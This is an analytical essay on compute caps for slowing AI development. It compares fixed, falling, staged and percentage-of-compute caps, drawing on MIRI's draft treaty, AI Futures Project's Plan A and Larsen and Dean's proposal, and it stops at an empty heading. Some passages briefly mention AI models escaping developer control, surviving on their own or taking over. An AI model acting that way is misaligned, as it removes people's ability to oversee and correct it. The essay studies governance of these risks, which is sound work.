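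The plan's first phase consists of national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, with international institutions to follow. A fixed FLOP limit could not prevent it for that long on its own. If efficiency tripled every year for 20 years, it would rise about 3.5 billion-fold, and a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today would take about 15 minutes to train on a single A100. The trend surely won't continue that long, but even a small part of it would make a fixed limit obsolete well before the 20 years ended.

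The ban on AIs that improve AIs would slow this down, but critics like it least of all the conditions. The critique describes the conditions as costly and predicts that the measures behind them will be unpopular. In a forum discussion of the plan, its defenders replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A reader pointed out that this category seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

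### Letting one body exceed the cap

Some proposals would let a single international body train above the limit that binds everyone else. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which member states would run together and which alone could develop the most advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it among earlier treaty ideas. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is looser and would let an international agency authorize development beyond the limits.

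Critics answer that if models above the cap are safe, countries will want to build their own, and if they aren't, leaving them to an international body makes them no safer, because the risk of a model escaping its developer's control doesn't depend on who the developer is. Scher and colleagues similarly write that nobody can currently align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

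The strength of this objection depends on where the danger comes from. Some of it comes from competition, theft and careless release. One well-guarded laboratory without rivals would pose less danger from all three than ten companies racing each other, even if the models were identical.

For loss of control during training, what matters is whether the risks of different runs are independent. Suppose each run above the cap has a 2% chance of disaster, and it depends on accidents particular to that run. Ten developers doing one run each then face a combined risk of

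$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{10} \approx 18\%$$

while a single body doing one run faces 2%. But suppose the 2% is instead the chance that *any* model of that size is uncontrollable with current methods. Then all ten runs succeed or fail together, and cutting their number to one leaves the risk at 2%. The objection is right about this second kind of risk, which is the kind that worries MIRI most.

Even then, the dilemma leaves out models that are probably but not certainly safe. Since nobody knows where the danger starts, a cautious cap will forbid some harmless models. One body could go slightly past the cap, study the result for a year and stop if it found something alarming. Ten competing developers would find it hard to wait that long. This is a reasonable case for exempting a single body, provided it does go slowly, but member states that had paid for a laboratory might well press it for results.

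MIRI would delay that step. The possible conditions that Scher and colleagues list for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored development project, an alignment field with a track record of several years, and strong controls on misuse.

An exempt consortium would also be a permanent leader above the developers converging at the cap. If it trained at $10^{26}$ FLOP while everyone else stopped at $10^{24}$, it would have a hundredfold advantage in compute even if it published all its methods. Followers could narrow the capability gap by distilling from it, so the consortium would have to decide whether to sell access to its models.

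### Binding the leaders or binding everyone

A rule that covers only frontier companies needs fewer inspectors, and a government can impose it on its own companies without a treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from capabilities research and development, which includes training stronger models. They estimate that limiting this work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. An appendix discusses how to confine the scheme to frontier companies.

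If the law names the companies it covers, a newcomer can legally overtake them. If it covers every company above a certain size, the same rule eventually applies to followers as they grow. In either case, companies could also move work to companies the law doesn't cover. Larsen and Dean list compute from outside the company among the loopholes they worry about most, along with capabilities work labeled as something else.

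How much time a rule gains depends on how quickly the developers it doesn't cover can catch up. Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to close it if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. The group thinks American rules alone can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or possibly decades.

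These estimates assume a halt. A limit on the *share* of compute is easier on the leaders than a limit on the size of a run, and it can leave them ahead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If China has 1 unit, the US has 9, and a 15% limit would let the US use 1.35 for capabilities research and development. Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company uses 64% of its compute for this work. If China did the same, it would use 0.64, less than half the American figure. This treats each country's compute as one pool, which overstates the American advantage if China can combine its companies' chips and the US can't. A limit on run size doesn't protect the leaders in this way, because an unrestricted follower can train a larger model.

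Applying the cap to everyone closes that route, but the amount of monitoring required depends heavily on where the cap is set. With a universal cap at $10^{27}$ FLOP, governments would need to watch only the few developers with enough chips to reach it. Under MIRI's limit of 16 chips, they would also have to monitor clusters the size of a well-funded university lab's. A treaty can also bind only its members. For non-members, MIRI proposes denying them chips through export controls, then using sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

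### Three developers under four rules

Suppose developer A trains with $10^{26}$ FLOP, B with $10^{25}$ and C with $10^{24}$. Without a cap, each developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, which is Heim and Koessler's figure for the largest runs. Efficiency triples each year, B and C get new methods half a year late, and all three may keep their old models. The table gives the effective compute of each developer's best model after four years, with A's current model set to 1.

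| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 21,000 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Cap on A alone, at $10^{26}$ | 81 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Common cap at $10^{25}$ | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Common cap at $10^{24}$ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Freeze of each at its present level | 81 | 4.7 | 0.47 |

For example, suppose B has no cap and starts with a tenth of A's compute. If B's compute grows fourfold a year for four years and its methods improve threefold a year for three and a half years, its effective compute reaches $0.1 \times 4^{4} \times 3^{3.5} \approx 1{,}200$ times A's compute at the start.

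Capping only A moves it from first place to last among the three. B's models overtake A's after about 2.1 years, and C's do after 3.7. The cap lowers the best model in the world from 21,000 to 1,200, but at these growth rates that delays progress by only 14 months. The delay would be longer if B and C depended on copying A.

A cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP on every developer binds B at once and C after 20 months. A has to make its new runs ten times smaller, and its old model remains the best for about two years, until better methods make up the difference. After that, A leads by a factor of 1.7, entirely because it gets new methods first.

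Under the common cap at $10^{24}$, all three developers may train equally large models from the first day. But A's old model is still the best after four years, because A needs 4.2 years to match it with a new one and the others need 4.7. C has no model of its own from before the cap to use in the meantime, so it would need A or B to publish the weights of theirs. This cap is the closest of the four to MIRI's agreement, which would also try to stop methods from improving and so would preserve A's advantage for longer.

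Under the freeze, A stays 17 times ahead of B and 173 times ahead of C in effective compute, although C matches A's *current* model after 4.7 years. The freeze is probably the easiest rule for A to accept and the hardest for C. It also rewards developers for rushing through the biggest run they can afford before regulators measure their level, and it needs a separate rule for companies that don't exist yet.

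These numbers are sensitive to how fast methods improve. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, A would reach 100 under the common cap at $10^{24}$, and B and C would reach about 32. The numbers are also sensitive to which governments sign. If C's government stayed outside a treaty that capped A and B at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and C could still buy chips, C would have the best model of the three after about two years. By the fourth year, C would be at 120, compared with 8.1 for A and 4.7 for B.

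## Falling caps that offset more efficient training

Every cap compared so far allows a fixed number of FLOP, so the models it permits improve as training methods improve. A falling cap would offset this improvement by lowering the number.

The idea of a falling cap dates from the first months of the public debate about slowing AI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, an article for *Time*, called instead for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. He wanted governments to cap training compute and lower the cap over the following years as algorithms became more efficient, but he named neither a starting level nor a rate of decrease. That October, *Taking control* (2023) proposed an "initial" limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP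 and noted that new techniques regularly make AI more powerful for a given amount of compute.

### The rule and its timetable

Suppose a cap starts at $C_0$ and methods become $g$ times as efficient each year. After $t$ years, a developer training at a cap of $C(t)$ with the latest methods has effective compute of $C(t) \times g^{t}$. To hold this at $C_0$, the cap has to follow

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

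The time it takes to fall to some lower level $C_1$ is then

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

For a cap that starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP, this gives:

| | $g = 3$ | $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each month | 9% | 17% |
| Cap after one year | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Cap after two years | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Cap after four years | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Time to reach $10^{22}$ | 4.2 years | 2 years |

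A cap that followed this rule exactly would stop progress in new models, at least as far as training compute determines it. A follower that gets new methods half a year late would match the leader's current model in six months under a fixed cap, but would never match it under this one, because the limit drops as fast as the follower's methods improve. At any given time, the follower is behind by the same factor under either cap, 1.7 at $g = 3$.

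But more developers could reach the cap. MIRI puts the cost of a $10^{24}$ FLOP run at about a million dollars, so a $10^{22}$ run would cost about \$10,000 even if chips got no cheaper. A falling cap therefore puts more developers at the limit than a fixed one does, but with weaker models.

A falling cap most benefits leaders that are allowed to keep their old models. In the earlier example with three developers, a fixed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP brought B and C to about half of A's current effective compute after four years. If the cap fell from the same starting point, no new model would ever exceed 1% of A's current effective compute. A's old model would stay 17 times ahead of B's and 173 times ahead of C's for as long as the cap lasted. Freezing each developer at its own level would maintain the same gaps but let everyone's models improve.

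### When small clusters can reach the cap

The cap can't fall forever, because inspectors have to be able to find the runs it forbids. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need 730 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. A one-year run therefore reaches

$$10^{24} \times \frac{365}{730} = 5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

At $g = 3$, the cap falls below this in under eight months. After 1.9 years the same cluster could reach the cap in three months, and once the cap fell to $10^{22}$, it could do so within a week.

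Breaking the cap slightly wouldn't be a disaster, since a model trained at the lowered cap is only as capable as one that was legal at the start. The danger is that a small cluster can go far past it. After 4.2 years at $g = 3$, a two-year run on 16 H100s would still perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundred times the cap by then. With the methods of that time, this would be equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP at the start, as much as A's model used.

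Monitoring therefore has to expand as the cap falls, or be broad from the start. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train. If efficiency triples each year, training the same model takes only about 1,000 two years later.

The obvious response is to lower the limit on the size of unmonitored clusters. To preserve the two-year margin at $g = 3$, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. It would drop below one H100 after 2.5 years, and after 4.6 years even a chip a tenth as fast would exceed it. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They aren't sure that monitoring these computers would be possible and don't think it would be desirable.

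Even the first cuts would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They nevertheless suggest that the limit might have to come down to eight H100s. A defense of roughly that number appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The argument is that something would be lost, but the rule would hamper only a few people because nine H100s cost at least \$270,000. That's a fair answer for now. But halving the limit would offset less than eight months of efficiency gains at $g = 3$, and a few more halvings would bring inspectors into small offices and private homes.

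Another option is to limit memory, which Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* as a way to stop people from combining many small clusters into one large training run. Training has to keep the model's parameters in memory, along with several working values for each. By a common rule of thumb, this takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s can hold about 80 billion parameters, close to the ideal size for a $10^{24}$ FLOP run. The ideal size shrinks only with the square root of compute, so a memory limit could fall more slowly than the cap, by a factor of 1.7 a year at $g = 3$. It would still have to fall, because at $10^{22}$ FLOP the ideal model fits on two H100s, and a limit set for the original cap would no longer constrain anyone.

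Barnett suggests that if memory limits failed, internet providers could look for the traffic a distributed training run produces, or intelligence agencies could take on the job. Competent violators might be able to disguise the traffic, and looking for it would mean more surveillance of everyone else's internet use.

### Restricting research

All of these measures respond to better methods after somebody has found them. Governments could also try to slow the search, so that the cap wouldn't have to fall as fast. If restrictions on research cut $g$ from 3 to 1.5, the fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP would take 11 years instead of 4.2.

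Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A cap falling threefold a year would take 1.8 years to offset that. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that no cap could contain it.

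Their draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish research that was prohibited outright. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe.

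Whether this could work depends on how many people can make progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware would be hard to notice. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

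Secrecy on this scale has some precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Restrictions on AI research would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does, and much of the underlying knowledge is already public.

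Scher and colleagues call their restrictions narrow. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, argues more bluntly that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". For general-purpose AI, the page's description seems more accurate, since almost any useful advance in training would be on the restricted list.

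Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the current path is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That argument is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but otherwise the public would be under surveillance for little benefit.

### Whether a cap slows research by itself

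Research bans would matter less if a compute cap slowed research anyway. Researchers test ideas by training models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the pace of improvement depends on the compute available for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find, and leaves out researchers' labor, partly for simplicity. On this assumption, a limit on total compute would slow research, but a limit on the size of each run might do little. If the cap fell from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, the leader with 100,000 A100s could use the same total compute to do about 10,000 runs at the cap instead of 100.

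The most direct evidence on how much compute research needs comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). It catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

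Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so don't need a long training run to show that they work. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. One is a method for splitting work between chips, which its developers tested on the equivalent of about 350 H100s.

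Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various limits on the total compute a research team may use. His full list gives these counts:

| Limit on total compute | All 36 innovations | The 22 from before 2023 | The 14 from 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 18 | 15 | 3 |

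A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks these figures overstate a cap's effect, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer. A cap on each run would have blocked even fewer innovations than the table suggests, since the totals cover all the experiments in a paper.

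The last column is less reassuring for researchers under a cap, since a limit of $10^{22}$ FLOP would have allowed 19 of the 22 older innovations but only five of the 14 newer ones. Barnett finds that compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. He projects a median of $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028 and thinks caps at that level may then slow progress. A falling cap would restrict researchers further, because the limit would drop while the compute that innovations use grows.

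The method can't measure how much compute an innovation requires. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the larger runs that later confirm an idea works at scale, so the research used more compute than the table shows. But researchers had little reason to save compute, so some could have managed with less. The study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts every innovation equally, so a cap that blocked half of them might have prevented much more or much less than half of the progress.

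That last gap matters a great deal, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured how much compute small models of old and new designs needed to reach the same error. To reach a fairly high error, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. To reach a lower error, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times less. So the transformer took little compute to invent, but much of its value appears only in large runs, which a cap would prevent.

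Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. An earlier estimate for all scales was 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. If new methods improve efficiency less in small runs, a falling cap needn't fall as fast as the formula requires. For example, if a year's new methods give a tenfold gain at $10^{24}$ FLOP but only a fivefold gain at $2 \times 10^{23}$, lowering the cap to $2 \times 10^{23}$ is enough to hold effective compute constant, whereas the formula with $g = 10$ would give a cap of $10^{23}$. It's unclear how large this effect would be in practice, because the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters.

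### Scheduled cuts and cuts triggered by evidence

A regulator could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, or wait for evidence that methods have improved. Developers can plan around a schedule, and nobody has to prove that models have become more dangerous before each cut. But a schedule depends on a forecast of $g$ and doesn't adjust for sudden jumps.

Under MIRI's draft, an international technical body could revise the thresholds based on tests of models from monitored runs. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The agreement as a whole would come up for review every three years, by which time efficiency would have risen 27-fold at $g = 3$ and a thousandfold at $g = 10$. The technical body would therefore have to make nearly all the adjustments to the cap.

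AI Futures Project also wants governments to measure the capabilities of frontier models, ideally with some private tests that developers can't prepare for, and adjust compute rules accordingly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues more broadly for rules that respond to evidence. It argues that a slowdown does the most good in certain critical ranges of capability, so a rule that applies equally at all times wastes much of its effect.

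But evidence takes time to collect, and if each cut came six months late, developers would have 1.7 times the intended effective compute at $g = 3$ and 3.2 times at $g = 10$. A schedule also keeps working when governments are deadlocked. The best arrangement is probably a schedule for the ordinary trend, with tests to correct the rate and an emergency power for jumps like the transformer.

### What a lower cap cannot undo

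How long governments can afford to wait for evidence depends on what they could still reverse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how hard it would be to recover:

| Recovery | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Possible | Developers defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lose credibility |
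| Difficult | Existing chips become untraceable; new chip production becomes untraceable; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms or heavy use of inference make training limits less effective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can survive on its own |

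Broadly, political failures are the easiest to reverse and spreading knowledge is the hardest. A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind, and police can look for smuggled chips, but nobody can make researchers forget a better way to train models. Barnett chose these categories by judgment, without measurements, so the middle row in particular is open to argument. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections only after refusing them for decades, so "possible" seems optimistic for that kind of failure.

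Barnett adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. He recommends less drastic steps that would keep a halt possible, such as tracking chips and keeping their production in a few places, and doesn't think AI has to be halted now. His argument supports those steps better than it supports a particular cap, because uncertainty about where the danger begins could justify a cap at almost any level.

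A lower cap also does nothing about models that developers have already trained. Suppose a regulator cuts the cap from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP because a new model did alarmingly well in a test. That model and all the others trained under the old limit still exist. The new model may have taken 10,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. If its developer has published the weights, anyone with a small cluster can keep using it.

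Ordering the developer to delete the model may not help. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, as well as saved checkpoints, and even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett writes that a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

Developers can also keep improving old models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Post-training also becomes more efficient as methods improve, so the draft's limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on further training of these models would have to fall along with the cap. At $g = 3$, the limit would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 2.1 years, which 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in a week.

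## Staged caps that rise in agreed steps

A falling cap is meant to keep AI capability from rising, and governments have to search for ever smaller groups of chips to enforce it. A staged cap lets capability rise, but only in steps that the participants agree on. Its supporters mostly share the fears behind a freeze but doubt that a freeze would last.

### Why let the limit rise

The most detailed staged proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, makes his own case for it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI freeze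 ended the same way before anyone had solved alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend), the race would resume with better chips and methods. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise thinks halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder.

Hidden projects also gain from waiting, because training methods become more efficient. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% for a secret project. To match what all the world's chips could have trained at the start, that project would need methods to become $1/0.015 \approx 67$ times as efficient. That would take 3.8 years at $g = 3$, or 10.4 years if restrictions on research cut $g$ to 1.5. According to Alexander, the group itself calculates that a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a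 decisive advantage. Under a freeze, legal projects stand still during that time. If legal compute instead doubles every year, the hidden chips make up less than 0.05% of the total after five years.

Delay has other drawbacks. Alexander lists dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and expects them to outweigh the remaining risk from AI at some point. He puts that point decades rather than centuries away.

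A freeze could still be the better option. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if the deal collapsed. A Plan A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful in a world without a legal AI industry. The choice depends on how long such a deal would hold and how many chips inspectors would miss, and nobody has good evidence on either.

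### Plan A's ceiling and permits

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They send all new chips and nearly all existing ones to data centers that both countries can inspect, and companies have to publish their AI research. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still train and sell the models. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and by then dozens of companies have caught up.

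The ceiling applies to capability, and a FLOP limit would be a poor substitute because a rising ceiling on capability can require a falling cap on compute. Suppose governments want effective compute at the cap to double each year while methods become three times as efficient. They would have to cut the legal FLOP by a third each year. If they doubled it instead, effective compute would grow sixfold each year.

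Plan A tries to avoid this by slowing research on methods, so that most progress comes from additional chips, which governments can count and, if the deal fails, destroy. It says mandatory publication should help, because a company gains less from a new method that its rivals can read about. One forum commenter objected that companies would still benefit from being first. Another reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

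During the pause, governments also limit how much AI there is. A data center full of expert-level models is a workforce that grows with the number of chips. Plan A uses cap-and-trade, the European Union's system for carbon emissions, in which governments fix a total and companies buy and sell permits for shares of it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who heads AI Futures Project, write that nations use these permits to hold growth to one doubling a year, and that the proceeds pay for a dividend to every citizen. Personal computers and game consoles would at first be exempt. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to require permits for those chips too, or a redesign that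 makes them useless for training.

The permits help followers less than the ceiling does. A follower that reaches the ceiling has a model as good as the leader's, but a richer company can buy more permits and run many more copies of its model.

### Recommendations, fiction and odds

AI Futures Project recommends the scenario's deal, shared ceiling and pause, but doesn't expect governments to adopt them. It does predict what would follow if they made the deal. For instance, the economy would grow by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. The dates are there mostly because a story needs them. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if aligned AI systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

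*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who criticized drafts of the plan. He calls the result selectively optimistic because readers can't easily tell which events the authors are aiming for and which they included for realism.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. If 15% is right, Plan A is a good proposal only for someone who already believes the present course is much more dangerous, and a reader who puts that risk at 2% should reject the plan.

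### A version for one country

*How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026 after about a week's work, adapts the idea for the American government acting alone. It lists four options, roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The second measure allows research to resume but requires companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to particular uses, for example 70% to serving customers and 25% to published safety research. If both are shares of total compute, that leaves 5% for everything else. The third measure is an alternative to the second and lets companies automate AI research only with older models.

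The last option limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and a company might have to stay below a 1% existential risk per month. That would let a company with a strong safety case move faster, and it would reward developers for choosing safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. But 1% a month is a lot. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of

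$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

and five such companies, if their risks were independent, would together run a risk of 45%. A limit on each company therefore allows more total risk as followers catch up, unless regulators tighten it for every new arrival. AI Futures Project considers this the best regime in principle but admits that risk assessments are subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

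By December the group wanted to start sooner. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Lifland was answering Amodei, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far more than the American lead allows.

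### Capping a share of compute

The limit that Larsen and Dean propose on the share of compute for capabilities work covers more than the training of stronger models. It also covers experiments on algorithms and data, the AI agents that help with this work, and customer traffic that the company later uses for training. Their illustration, which uses a limit of 20%, looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
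|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which keeps the cost down because the company can sell it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, suggests that more of it should go to safety research. Gan models a regulator who tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend on an assumed rate at which additional compute produces useful safety knowledge,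 and nobody has measured that rate.

To show that it is complying, a company would first log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time used and the person or account responsible. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using AI and human reviewers. It would publish the totals with an error estimate about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean suggest including these reports in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real liability.

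Each report would also describe some randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to come up. Suppose a company has mislabeled a fraction $f$ of the compute in that category. The chance that at least one mislabeled project appears in the sample is

$$1 - (1 - f)^{30}$$

which is 96% if $f$ is 10% and 45% if it is 2%. Even the smaller deception would almost certainly turn up within a few months of reports. Auditors would still have to recognize it from a description that the company wrote.

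Auditors also can't learn about unlogged chips from an honest account of the logged ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule that slows AI requires auditors to check both that the account is honest and that no chips are missing, because a company can break any of these rules on hardware that nobody is watching. Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not be reliable once companies had a strong incentive to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company limited to 15% for capabilities work could report 15% while using 21%, which is 40% more than its limit.

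Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap in January 2027 to cause a one-year delay. Measured against Kokotajlo's date, that means two years of progress would take three, so research would run at two-thirds of its normal speed with less than a quarter of its normal share of compute. This is plausible, since many past innovations needed little compute and the companies would keep adding chips. But the estimate is rough, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

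### Percentage caps and absolute caps

A percentage cap affects leaders and followers very differently from a cap on the amount of compute. Suppose company A has a million chips and company B has 100,000, and both would normally use 66% of their chips for capabilities work.

| Rule for capabilities work | Company A | Company B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 660,000 chips | 66,000 chips | 10 to 1 |
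| At most 15% of a company's chips | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10 to 1 |
| At most 15,000 chips | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1 to 1 |

The percentage cap cuts both research budgets by the same factor, so A keeps its tenfold advantage and convergence slows. Under the absolute cap, A may use only 1.5% of its chips for this work and B can match that amount, which speeds convergence. Parrack argues that compute will increasingly substitute for human researchers as AI improves. If so, the lead in chips that a percentage cap preserves would become more valuable each year.

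A percentage cap also loosens as companies grow. If A's total doubles every year, 15% of it exceeds A's original research budget after

$$\frac{\ln(66/15)}{\ln 2} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

To hold the research budget constant, the regulator would have to halve the percentage every year. The rule also encourages A to build more data centers and find more customers for them, because A needs about 6.7 additional chips for each one it wants to add to research. An absolute cap would not need yearly changes to hold the budget constant, and it would not encourage this expansion.

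Followers may also find the percentage hard to meet because they have no customers yet. A new company that rents 15,000 chips purely for research is using 100% of its compute for capabilities work. Under a 15% cap, it could use only 2,250 of those chips for research until it had something to sell. Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also let some of them catch up without any limit.

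### Telling capabilities research from other work

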